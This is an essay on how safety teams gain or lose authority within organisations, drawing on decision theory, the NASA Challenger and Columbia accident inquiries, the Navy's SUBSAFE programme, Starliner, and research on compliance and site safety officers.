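# Why Engineers Come to See Safety Teams as Overhead or Zealots, and What Gives Those Teams Authority

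## What safety teams do and why their colleagues doubt them

A safety team is a group of staff whose main job is to find and reduce the harm that their organisation's products or operations may cause. Their titles vary. Security engineers look for holes in software before attackers find them, and compliance officers check that a firm keeps to the law. Trust-and-safety staff limit abuse, fraud and harmful content on online platforms. Responsible-AI staff work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products, while evaluators test new AI models for dangerous behaviour. Governments have begun to ask specifically for such teams. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had voluntarily agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026.

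Line management, the chain of managers responsible for delivering the product, decides what engineers build and when it ships. A safety team is outside that chain. It reviews, tests and advises, and unless someone has given it more power, everything it achieves depends on a line manager choosing to change a plan. The team therefore needs internal legitimacy, which is colleagues' belief that its role and judgments are proper and deserve action. A good reputation outside the company does not create that belief. *Legitimating the legitimate* (2014), a study of ethics and compliance officers, found that most got their jobs because their employers faced challenges from outside, and then met major challenges from colleagues.

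Stop authority is the formal power to halt a launch, a test or a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) until someone settles a concern. A team that has this power on paper may never dare to use it, and engineers may defer to a team without it because they trust its judgment.

In a dispute over a launch, the burden of proof falls either on the engineers to show that the system is safe or on the safety team to show that it is not. Inconclusive evidence favours launching if the safety team carries the burden, and waiting if the engineers do. An assurance case is one way to place the burden on the engineers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of bounded claims about a system's safety, each backed by specified evidence. An assurance case can also name the people who must make, challenge and rule on the claims.

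Placation means hearing a concern, thanking the person who raised it, and leaving the decision unchanged. It can be sincere. Kroll and colleagues point out that being allowed to raise a concern does not prevent the outcome, and that this depends on whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive. They also warn about the "official dissident", someone appointed to criticise. Experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when others in the room see the dissent as a procedural exercise.

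Whole offices can work in the same way. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and programmes, including safety programmes, because society regards them as proper. Doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. But rules that win outside approval often interfere with the work, and organisations cope through decoupling, which means allowing a gap between their formal policies or offices and what staff do day to day. Light inspection helps to preserve the gap, since close inspection would put it on record. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether society loses overall from this arrangement.

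The sociologist Lauren Edelman examined a related problem in a 1992 article on American civil rights law. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises it, the Civil Rights Act outlawed discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what compliance meant and how to measure it. Such an employer can build a structure that signals compliance but changes little else, and Kroll and colleagues cite Edelman's work on this danger. Vague duties also encourage companies to aim low. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming (attacking one's own AI model to find its faults), a participant said the company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would aim to be "the second least".

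### Two complaints

Engineers who doubt a safety team tend to complain either that it is overhead, which takes time and money and adds nothing to the product, or that its members are zealots, who object out of conviction rather than on evidence.

People often complain that a safety team is overhead and that its members are zealots, but the two complaints need different answers. The first is about the time and money the team uses, and the team can answer it by reviewing faster, dropping checks that never find anything, or showing what its checks have saved. The charge of zealotry is about judgment, so only a record of good judgment can answer it. Halving review time gives engineers no reason to believe the team's warnings, and a team whose warnings are excellent may still take six weeks over a form that needs one week.

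Decoupling can make the first complaint true. Meyer and Rowan call ceremonial activities "pure costs from the point of view of efficiency", and an engineer who fills in a review form that nobody will act on is right to call it overhead. The engineer sees only the form, though the fault may lie with whoever set up the office without giving it any power.

### When an objection is worth a delay

An invented example shows how far a sound team can look like a foolish one. Let p be the chance that a launch fails seriously, L the cost of such a failure, and D the cost of a delay long enough to find and fix the fault. Going ahead costs pL on average and waiting costs D, so objecting is worthwhile when

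pL > D, or equivalently p > D/L.

If a failure costs as much as 50 delays, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

Now suppose the team objects to 20 launches, each with a 5% chance of failing, and that a delay prevents the failure. Managers who heed every objection accept 20 delays and avoid one failure on average (20 × 0.05). Since a failure does as much harm as 50 delays, they come out 30 delays ahead. Managers who ignore every objection will typically see 19 of the 20 launches go well, so even a well-calibrated team (one whose 5% risks come true about 5% of the time) looks wrong most of the time. The chance that none of the launches fails is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so in more than a third of such companies the team objects 20 times and nothing bad happens, even though its advice was worth taking.

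Meteorologists have long used this rule, and Roulston and Smith (2004) applied it to Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Responding to a cry costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf attack costs it $600, the value of three sheep at $200 each. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. At that threshold, as many as 90% of his cries can be false alarms even if his probabilities are reliable, but the villagers stopped responding when about 67% had been false.

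Roulston and Smith then worked out what a forecaster should do about listeners like these. In their simplest version, the share of warnings that people act on equals the forecaster's threshold, so warning at 30% gets a response 30% of the time. This version also assumes that every forecast probability is equally common and that precautions cost almost nothing compared with the loss. If people acted on every warning, the forecaster should warn at the slightest risk. With these listeners, the benefit of warning at threshold x is proportional to x(1 − x²), the response rate multiplied by the losses that the warnings cover, and it peaks at 1/√3, or about 58%. The model concerns weather and assumes its response curve, but the lesson carries over to safety teams. A team among impatient colleagues may do best to keep quiet about many risks that merit a delay, which preserves its credibility but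 lets those risks through to launch.

The two complaints concern different parts of the inequality. Engineers who call the team zealots are claiming that it inflates p or L, while those who call it overhead are claiming that D is larger than the team admits or that the delay achieves nothing. The example assumed that a delay always prevents the failure. If it does so only a fraction e of the time, the condition becomes epL > D. With p at 5% and L at 50 times D, e must exceed 40%. An engineer may accept the 5% and still think that another month of review would turn up nothing. That is a reasonable objection, and better evidence about p will not settle it.

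### Why the benefit goes unseen

Following a safety team's advice does less for the team's reputation than one might expect. When managers delay a launch and the product then works, nobody can easily tell whether the delay prevented a failure or was unnecessary. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, Repenning and Sterman made more than a dozen case studies of firms trying to improve their processes, in industries from semiconductors to oil. They found that most organisations rewarded last-minute rescues more than the work that prevents crises. The rescuers rose to senior posts and were likely to favour people like themselves. Safety review differs from maintenance and process improvement, but all three require a sacrifice now to prevent problems later.

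Staff whose managers judge them on shipping suffer from a delay but seldom from the failure it might prevent. One supervisor told Repenning and Sterman about production-line leaders who would not stop to fix a fault, however much scrap the line was making, because they had a daily count to hit. Suppose that a product manager in the invented example bears the whole cost of a delay but only a tenth of the cost of a failure, since the rest falls on customers, other departments or a successor. She would then accept a delay only if the risk of failure were above 20%, instead of 2%, so she would not delay for a 5% risk. She could reason this way without being careless. Kroll and colleagues describe a general pattern in which incentives draw effort towards new functions and away from safety work, which people see as adding cost and slowing projects.

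People can mistake the effects of incentives like these for character. Repenning and Sterman found managers blaming poor results on lazy or undisciplined staff when the system of work was the cause, an example of the fundamental attribution error. A similar mistake probably contributes to the complaint that safety teams are zealots. Safety officers object repeatedly because it is their job, but engineers attribute the objections to temperament.

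### When the colleagues are right

None of this shows that any particular team deserves a hearing. A bad team can claim as easily as a good one that sound warnings usually look wrong. Incentives can also bias safety teams as well as their colleagues, since people who will be blamed for a failure but lose nothing from a delay have reason to object too often. If the 20 launches really carried a risk of 0.5% each, heeding every objection would still cause 20 delays, while the expected losses avoided would equal only five.

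A safety team may also be wasteful without being wrong about anything. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their own tasks. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, notes that American law in many fields reduces liability for companies that can show an "effective" internal compliance structure, and argues there is little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct.

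A record of predictions and outcomes would separate the good team from the bad one. Before each launch, whether or not it objected, the team would write down the failure it feared, how likely that failure was, and the date by which it should have appeared. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) uses four categories for storm warnings that would also fit launches: a hit, a false alarm, a miss, or a correct decision to stay silent. Its formulas also show how accurate the team must be for the company to benefit, on average, from listening to it. If one launch in a hundred would fail and a failure costs as much as 50 delays, the team must be slightly more than twice as likely to object to a launch that would fail as to a sound one. A team that objects at random, or to everything, does not meet that standard.

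Keeping such a record is harder than it sounds. A delay that works removes the failure that would have vindicated the team, so someone has to log whether the extra time turned up a real defect. Overruled objections give cleaner evidence, though managers presumably overrule the ones that look weakest. Numbers are the other difficulty. Compare a team that is right to put the risk at 5% with one that claims 5% when the truth is 1%, which is below the threshold in the example:

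| Objections overruled | Chance of no failure if the risk is 5% | Chance of no failure if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

It is hard to tell the two teams apart after twenty launches without a disaster. A hundred would be enough, but few companies will overrule the same team a hundred times on comparable launches. Defects and near misses are more common than disasters, so a usable record would have to count those too.

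Even when a safety team has a good record, it is unclear how many false alarms are acceptable. Stephenson simulated runs of 30 forecasts of a rare hazard and found that a forecaster who wants the smallest average loss should warn on 8% of the occasions when nothing would happen, while one who wants to limit the rare, very large total losses should warn on 23% of them. A company that could not survive its worst case should therefore accept more needless objections than one that only wants to keep its average loss low.

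### Four questions to ask of any safety team

Two equally skilled safety teams can fare quite differently because their organisations give them different roles in decisions. Four questions show the difference, whether the organisation is a space agency, a bank or an AI company.

1. To whom does the team report? If the head of product sets its budget and its promotions, the team depends on the person it may have to obstruct. A separate line to the chief executive or the board eases that, perhaps at the price of distance from the engineers' daily work.

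2. What can the team stop? Kroll and colleagues list safety review without a veto among the signs that commercial incentives have taken over in AI development. A power to delay, or to force a decision upwards, lies somewhere between a veto and mere advice.

3. Who must prove what when there is a dispute? At a risk of 5% nobody can prove that a launch will fail, and nobody can prove that it won't. Whichever side carries the burden will lose most of the arguments.

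4. What happens after someone overrules an objection? A named manager may have to accept the risk in writing, the dispute may go to a higher level, or a reviewer may come back to it once the product is in use. If nothing at all happens, the team has met with placation, and the organisation has also thrown away the evidence of whether the team was right.

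## NASA's safety office before and after the two shuttle accidents

NASA, the American space agency, lost two space shuttles and everyone aboard them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up over Texas on its way home on 1 February 2003. At launch, a shuttle consisted of an orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, attached to a large external fuel tank with a solid rocket booster on either side. NASA had safety staff at the time of both accidents, and its engineers already knew about both faults. Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on flights before Challenger's last, and foam had been hitting orbiters for two decades before it destroyed Columbia. The line managers were those who ran the shuttle programme, and they were responsible for cost and schedule as well as for flying each mission.

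### Safety staff before Challenger

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard many hours of testimony in which nobody mentioned NASA's safety staff, and it called its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program". On the day before the launch, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

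Most of NASA's safety staff worked for the people they were supposed to check. At Marshall, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready to fly. NASA's chief engineer had overall charge of safety from headquarters, with a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth. Marshall's safety workforce shrank as the number of flights rose, apparently because managers believed that an "operational" shuttle needed less checking than an experimental one.

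The safety staff also did poor work. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments. On the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found one case of damage to these O-rings. From the tenth flight through the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the flights had some. Spotting such trends is a basic reliability task, but nobody at Marshall put the figures together. Wiley Bunn, who ran Marshall's reliability office, told the commission that, looked at properly, the data "just jumps off the page". Three years before the accident, the programme had also stopped requiring the project offices to report safety problems and trends to its managers at Johnson Space Center. Johnson's director of safety had proposed the change to cut paperwork.

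NASA had a form of stop authority called a "launch constraint", which marked a problem serious enough to justify not flying. After bad O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall put one on each of the next six flights but told nobody outside Marshall, and the flights went ahead.

Thiokol's engineers therefore went into the teleconference without a safety office to back them or the trend analysis that such an office should have produced. They warned about the cold weather, but, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they lacked the data to persuade managers that a launch was unsafe. The commission concluded that NASA had required Thiokol to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that launching was safe.

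### A new office with the old dependence

The commission recommended a headquarters safety office that was independent of the programmes and had direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA set up the office within weeks but did not give it that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what followed.

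The centres' safety offices were most clearly dependent for money, since most of their funds came from the programmes whose safety they oversaw. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, objected in 1990, but NASA had still not changed the arrangement in 2003. In practice, a programme bought as much safety work as its budget allowed, and the safety staff's jobs depended on that spending. Careers in safety lost prestige during these years. One manager at Johnson represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety at the same time, and before each launch he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

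The safety staff depended on the programme for information too. They could do little analysis of their own, so the accident board said they could either rubber-stamp the programme's engineering or try to win an argument in committee against people who nearly always knew more. The head of the headquarters safety office signed the certificate that cleared each shuttle to fly, but a task force that reviewed the programme in 2002 concluded that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed three "keys" to every launch, held by NASA, the contractor that ran the shuttle, and a safety function with that independence and authority.

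### How foam became a maintenance problem

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external tank, and pieces of it broke off during launch. The shuttle's designers had required that no debris hit the orbiter, and the first strikes greatly worried NASA. But orbiters kept returning safely, with an average of 143 small gouges per flight in their heat-resistant tiles, and technicians repaired the damage. Engineers and managers gradually came to see these repairs as routine maintenance between flights.

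The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a book on the Challenger decision, saw the same gradual process in both accidents and called it the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a rule, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes normal practice. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. At Marshall and Thiokol, O-ring damage became an "acceptable flight risk" through a series of formal reviews. A few days after Columbia's loss, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as the probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan notes that someone in his position might have said the same about O-ring damage before 1986.

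The foam that mattered most came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. The accident board counted six losses of this foam before Columbia's last launch, two of which NASA had missed at the time. The sixth came in October 2002, two flights earlier, and dented a booster. NASA had declared every earlier loss it knew of an "in-flight anomaly", a label that required engineers, before the next launch, to fix the problem or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. After the October loss, the programme's managers rejected a recommendation to use the label. They asked the tank's engineers to investigate instead, and let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight.

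Safety officials took part when managers met to clear the next mission. The headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam again. The board later called the calculation "sleight-of-hand" and put the true rate of loss at about one flight in ten, ten times what the office had implied. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, challenged the claim that foam was "not a safety-of-flight issue", and the meeting agreed to call it an "accepted risk" instead. His challenge changed the wording, but the next mission flew with the same tank design.

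Six harmless foam losses are weak evidence that the seventh will be harmless. If one in six such losses would destroy an orbiter, the chance of getting through six in a row would still be (5/6)⁶, or about a third. The 112 flights without serious foam damage that managers cited in their slides are less reassuring than they sound, because most of them had exposed the orbiter only to smaller pieces.

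A long run of safe landings also changed how people heard warnings. Anyone who called foam dangerous in January 2003 was contradicting what the programme had concluded in its most rigorous review one mission earlier. Boeing engineers told Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted, that something the size of a large cooler had hit Columbia at 500 miles per hour. He pressed them for better reasons to want a photograph. The engineers asked why they were working so hard if managers already thought the damage was minor. He replied that they were new and would learn from the exercise.

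### Sixteen days in January 2003

Columbia took off on 16 January. The foam hit its left wing 82 seconds later, and engineers found the strike on film the next day. None of the cameras had a clear view of the impact, so the engineers wanted the military to photograph the orbiter in space. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three separate requests for these images.

1. On 17 January Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager at Kennedy.

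2. On 21 January Bob White, a manager at the main contractor, United Space Alliance, telephoned the programme's head of systems integration, Lambert Austin, on behalf of worried employees.

3. The same day Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who jointly led the Debris Assessment Team, the group analysing the strike, emailed his own managers in the engineering directorate. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote.

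Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, then asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request 90 minutes after making it. A NASA liaison later thanked the military for its prompt response and asked it to make sure future requests came through official channels.

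A contractor's manager told the team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what that meant, most of the team shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous to justify getting pictures, but they needed the pictures to show that it was dangerous. The board said this inverted the burden of proof, which in a dangerous operation should fall on those who say it is safe.

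The case for looking was strong under the previous section's rule that a precaution is worth taking if epL > D. L was the loss of an orbiter and seven lives. D was the trouble of turning the orbiter and interrupting some experiments, plus the cost of the military's help, which nobody tried to find out. Ham's argument was about e, the chance that the precaution would do any good. According to notes the board obtained, she said that even if they saw damage, they could do nothing about it. She had some support from the engineers, who found that no other path through the atmosphere would much reduce the heating near the strike. But managers had not studied repair, rescue or any other response before they decided that nothing would work.

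The engineers assessed the debris with a model called Crater, which its makers had tested on pieces of up to three cubic inches. This piece was about 400 times larger. The model predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this, partly because it had overstated damage in tests with small fragments. They concluded that they could not show a threat to the flight. The engineers were therefore unsure whether the wing was broken, and they and the managers were not cleanly divided. When a manager asked Rocha and several colleagues on 27 January whether they agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue, they all did, although most of the engineers still wanted pictures.

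The doubts in the team's findings dropped out as the findings were passed up to management. So many engineers came to the briefing on 24 January that they lined the hallway. An hour later Don McCormack, who had attended, summarised the briefing for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", and Ham asked whether the damage would mean anything more than replacing tiles after landing. He said it would not. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the debris strike.

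The safety staff had representatives on the Debris Assessment Team, in the engineering support room and on Ham's team, and the board found all of them "largely silent". On 22 January a headquarters safety manager asked O'Connor and a safety official at Johnson about military pictures. The Johnson official had heard that the strike was within past experience, and O'Connor said he would defer to shuttle management. O'Connor's office existed to check those managers, but it had no analysis of its own to compare with theirs.

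Engineers had no one else to appeal to when managers overruled them. After the refusal, Rocha wrote an email that called it "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioned the safety posters on NASA's walls that told staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the pictures through another channel. Rocha declined because he believed the programme's managers would still have to agree.

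### Taking the waiver away from the programme

The accident board concluded that the shuttle programme held too many powers at once. It controlled the schedule and budget, set the technical requirements, and decided when to waive them. A waiver let the shuttle fly with a part that did not meet the requirements. NASA listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the orbiter and crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, in a news report by Warwick.

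The board recommended two changes. The first was an independent technical authority that would control the requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and make its own check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The second change would give the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct authority over all the programme's safety staff. Those staff would then have a separate reporting line, much like that of bank risk officers who report to the bank's board.

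With such an authority in place, people who gained nothing from launching on time would have decided how to treat the October 2002 foam loss. They might still have decided wrongly, but they would have had to explain why the foam loss was not an anomaly, and a programme manager could not have settled the matter by assigning an action and moving its deadline.

### The submarine model

The board's main model was SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to keep submarines from flooding. The Navy started it two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, and restricted how deep each vessel could dive until it had passed a new certification. This kind of stop authority is useful because it allows restrictions short of a full veto, so an uncertified submarine could still go to sea within limits.

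SUBSAFE divides power among three parties. Programme managers build and run the submarines to a budget and a timetable. A technical authority is responsible for the safety requirements, and a separate organisation checks that each submarine complies with them. A programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from both of the other parties. The board found that the Navy granted few exceptions and that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure.

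SUBSAFE's record is good. The Navy lost one more submarine, Scorpion, in 1968, which had not yet received SUBSAFE certification, and it lost none at sea in the 35 years before the board's report. By then, the Navy's separate reactor programme, which also gives safety decisions to a technical authority, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. NASA's shuttles had spent a total of about three years in orbit.

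These figures cannot show how much of the success came from the division of powers. The board chose organisations that had done well and did not look for ones with the same structure that had failed. The Navy also builds submarines in classes and operates them for decades, so it learns about its machines far faster than NASA could from a handful of orbiters. The board's third example has a similar weakness. The Aerospace Corporation is a non-profit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those launches had a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches, but the two sets of launches may well have used different rockets.

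### Can outsiders know enough?

A separate authority may be cut off from the engineers who know the system. The accident board found that safety engineering at NASA was already separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence designs. The Crater analysis is another example. Boeing had just moved that work from California to Houston, where the engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to so large a piece of foam. More experienced people were still in California and might have warned against it, but nobody asked them. An independent reviewer in Washington would have needed to know about them.

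The organisations that the board admired dealt with this by putting expertise inside the independent body. The Aerospace Corporation had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The Navy's reactor programme rotated key headquarters staff through field posts, and its director served for at least eight years. The board stressed that the engineers who owned the requirements in that programme were responsible for safety and did not simply hand it to an oversight office. All this is expensive, which invites the complaint that safety is overhead. The board also worried that quality inspectors at Kennedy, who worked within the division that prepared the shuttles, would grow too familiar with the work they were checking.

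### NASA since Columbia

NASA reorganised its mission management meetings and created an independent engineering capacity before the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, according to BTW Media. An outside task group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. Discovery then shed a large piece of foam from another part of the tank, and NASA grounded the shuttle again to redesign it. The shuttle made 22 flights between 2005 and its retirement in 2011 without another fatal accident. This is weak evidence that the shuttle had become safer, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

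In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a flight meant to last 8 to 14 days. It lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station. NASA kept it there for months while analysing the problem, then brought it back empty. The astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. In February 2026, NASA published an independent investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions.

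Aerospace America reported that Isaacman blamed decision-making and leadership more than hardware. In remarks carried by The Space Review, he said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and created a culture of mistrust. The Florida broadcaster WLRN (2026) reported that the investigators found leaders "overly risk-tolerant", and that Isaacman described schedule pressure and tiredness after more than 30 launch attempts. He also described disagreements over whether to bring the astronauts home in Starliner. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, saw many of the same problems that he and two colleagues had found in their study of Columbia, where technical experts struggled to express dissent and share bad news.

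Unlike in 2003, NASA tested the thrusters on the ground while the crew waited, and the side that did not trust Starliner prevailed. Caution was far easier than it would have been on a shuttle, because the astronauts were safe aboard a space station and another company had a capsule to fetch them. The investigation also bears on the worry about outsiders. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) lists among the root causes a hands-off style of oversight that left NASA without enough knowledge of the spacecraft's systems. Boeing's engineers had that knowledge, but NASA had to decide whether to trust the capsule with its crew.

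## Compliance officers and site safety officers

Most safety teams do more ordinary work than NASA's, which oversaw a few famous machines. Site safety officers, for example, try to prevent injuries at factories, laboratories and building sites. Researchers have interviewed both compliance officers and site safety officers at length and followed some of them through the working day. These studies give a closer view of the officers' standing among colleagues than an accident inquiry can.

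### Why American companies created the posts

American companies created many of their compliance posts in response to the law. In 1991 the federal government issued guidelines for sentencing organisations convicted of crimes. They suggested that each organisation have someone in a "high-level position" oversee compliance, and a company that had not taken adequate steps to prevent misconduct risked a heavier penalty. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of corporate scandals, made financial disclosure, internal controls and auditor independence daily concerns that companies needed someone to track.

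The 1991 guidelines left the details open. The Ethics Resource Center's *Leading Corporate Integrity*, written jointly by five non-profits, describes how companies filled them in. Some chief executives declared themselves the ethics officer. Other companies appointed someone several levels below the chief executive, and they often added the work to the existing duties of the legal, finance or personnel department. Many officers felt set up to fail because they had too little money or authority. A 2006 Forbes article reported experts' fears that the officers served mainly as "window dressing".

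The five bodies thought that the reporting line was perhaps the biggest influence on an officer's credibility. They wanted the officer to report to the board or the chief executive, to have unfiltered access to the board, and to be dismissed only by the board. (European law later gave similar protection against dismissal to data protection officers, who oversee the handling of personal data.) They also wanted officers to have enough authority for colleagues to take their recommendations seriously, which is well short of stop authority. All five bodies served ethics and compliance officers, so they had reason to favour a higher rank for those officers.

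### Ethics officers among their colleagues

Linda Treviño and colleagues interviewed 40 ethics and compliance officers for *Legitimating the legitimate*. They used grounded theory, which means they built their explanation from the interviews instead of testing an existing one. Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, explained why colleagues doubt these officers in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017). She said business leaders assume that they "don't hire crooks" and so have little to worry about. But lapses can be hard to recognise, she said, and the scandals at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo seemed to involve employees who cut corners under pressure to meet performance standards.

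Treviño and colleagues found that favourable conditions inside a company may ease these doubts, and urged employers to provide them. Research on site safety officers identifies more specific conditions. The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review, describes an Australian study in which safety staff had more influence if they had good relations with senior managers, understood the business and prepared their case before arguing it. They had less influence if they lacked formal authority or if managers knew little about safety.

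The ethics officers also tried to gain acceptance. Some avoided the word "ethics", which they called the "e-word", and spoke of integrity or business principles instead. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, similarly advises officers to present ethics as an opportunity. Other officers reported how many staff they had trained or how many calls the ethics hotline had received. They needed these figures because, as den Nieuwenboer pointed out, success in their job is the absence of scandal.

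Hotline figures are a poor answer to the complaint that the compliance officer is overhead, because calls can rise while misconduct falls. Suppose employees commit 100 acts of misconduct in a year and colleagues report 10% of them, for 10 calls. The next year there are 60 acts and colleagues report 30%, for 18 calls. Misconduct has fallen by 40%, but calls have risen by 80%, and a sceptical manager could read the rise as proof that the programme is failing. An anonymous survey asking staff what misconduct they had seen and whether they had reported it would help to show whether misconduct had risen or staff were reporting more of it.

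*Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño et al., 2025) describes colleagues who see officers as a threat and officers who feel threatened in return. Officers also feel torn between dealing with people personally and impersonally. Those who stick to the rules may look like police, while those who make friends with colleagues may later have to investigate them.

Interviews are good evidence of what officers find difficult and what they try, but weak evidence of what works, because an officer who stops saying "ethics" cannot know whether that changed anyone's mind. The same limit applies to interviews with AI ethics staff. It helps to ask managers too, as another Australian study in the Safety and Health Innovation Network review did. The managers thought safety staff were most persuasive when they gave reasoned arguments and least persuasive when they made personal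 appeals or cited rules. The safety staff agreed that citing rules worked badly, but many still did it, often after a reasoned argument had failed, perhaps because they had nothing else left to try.

Colleagues are sometimes satisfied with the safety advice they get. HASANZ (2017), the umbrella body for New Zealand's workplace safety professions, surveyed 705 people, about a fifth of whom used safety advice rather than gave it. Roughly three-quarters of the businesses that answered were satisfied with the advice, and about 15% were dissatisfied. These figures probably overstate satisfaction, because HASANZ found many of its respondents through its own member organisations and some of the advisers were consultants the businesses had chosen to hire. The businesses wanted advisers with knowledge and experience, and often used the words "practical" and "pragmatic" in their answers.

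### What site safety officers believe and do

In *Benefactor or burden* (2018), Provan, Dekker and Rae studied how 13 senior safety professionals at one large energy company saw their own role. Provan, himself a safety professional, asked each of them four open questions about their background, their role, their successes and how companies should manage safety. In *What do safety professionals believe about themselves?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, he and Rae explain that they chose a single company so that differences between the interviewees could not come from differences between employers. But anything the 13 had in common might have come from the company rather than the profession.

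All 13 thought that relationships mattered more than formal authority, but they still wanted that authority for when persuasion failed. One said the job was about more than slamming the rules down on tables, and Rae took this as an admission that doing so was part of the job. They disagreed sharply about training. About half had safety degrees, the rest had come from jobs such as pilot, paramedic or mechanic, and each group belittled the other's preparation.

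Rae suggests that safety officers find it hard to insist on anything because almost every safety decision is also an operational, engineering or financial decision, so few questions are theirs alone to answer. A lawyer, by contrast, can tell managers what the law says, and an engineer can point to a calculation. Specific regulations settle a few safety disputes, such as whether someone may work at a certain height without fall protection. In the rest, Provan says, the people involved have to reach agreement. No rule then determines who has the burden of proof, and it usually falls on the safety officer who wants a costly change.

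Safety officers usually cannot overrule a manager. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes the common arrangement, in which line managers have the final say on safety within their own areas. Companies also give all workers an "authority to stop" their own work if they think it is unsafe, and safety officers encourage them to use it. A welder may therefore have clearer authority to stop a job than the safety officer who advises on it.

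When managers reject an officer's advice, the officer has to decide whether to keep supporting them. The people Provan interviewed felt a duty to draw a line, but each had to decide where. Many saw safety as a calling and took a rejection as a judgment on themselves. This lends some support to the complaint that safety staff are zealots, since the conviction that engineers sense is often real, though a warning can be correct however strongly the person giving it feels. That conviction may come from the job itself. Some interviewees said they did the work to keep people safe, but half an hour earlier they had told Provan that they studied safety because they missed their first choice of degree.

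To find out what such people do all day, Provan and colleagues interviewed 12 safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher spent more than 240 hours watching them work. They sorted the tasks into four kinds:

- *Administrative* work produces and maintains procedures and records.
- *Demonstrated* work shows outsiders that the organisation is safe.
- *Social* work expresses and reinforces the idea that safety matters.
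- *Physical* work changes the workplace itself.

The professionals did a lot of the first three, but the researchers found them doing no work aimed at reducing risks to workers. Managers put their own objectives ahead of the safety staff's advice. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) had already argued that much of what organisations do in the name of safety is a performance, which may or may not also prevent injuries.

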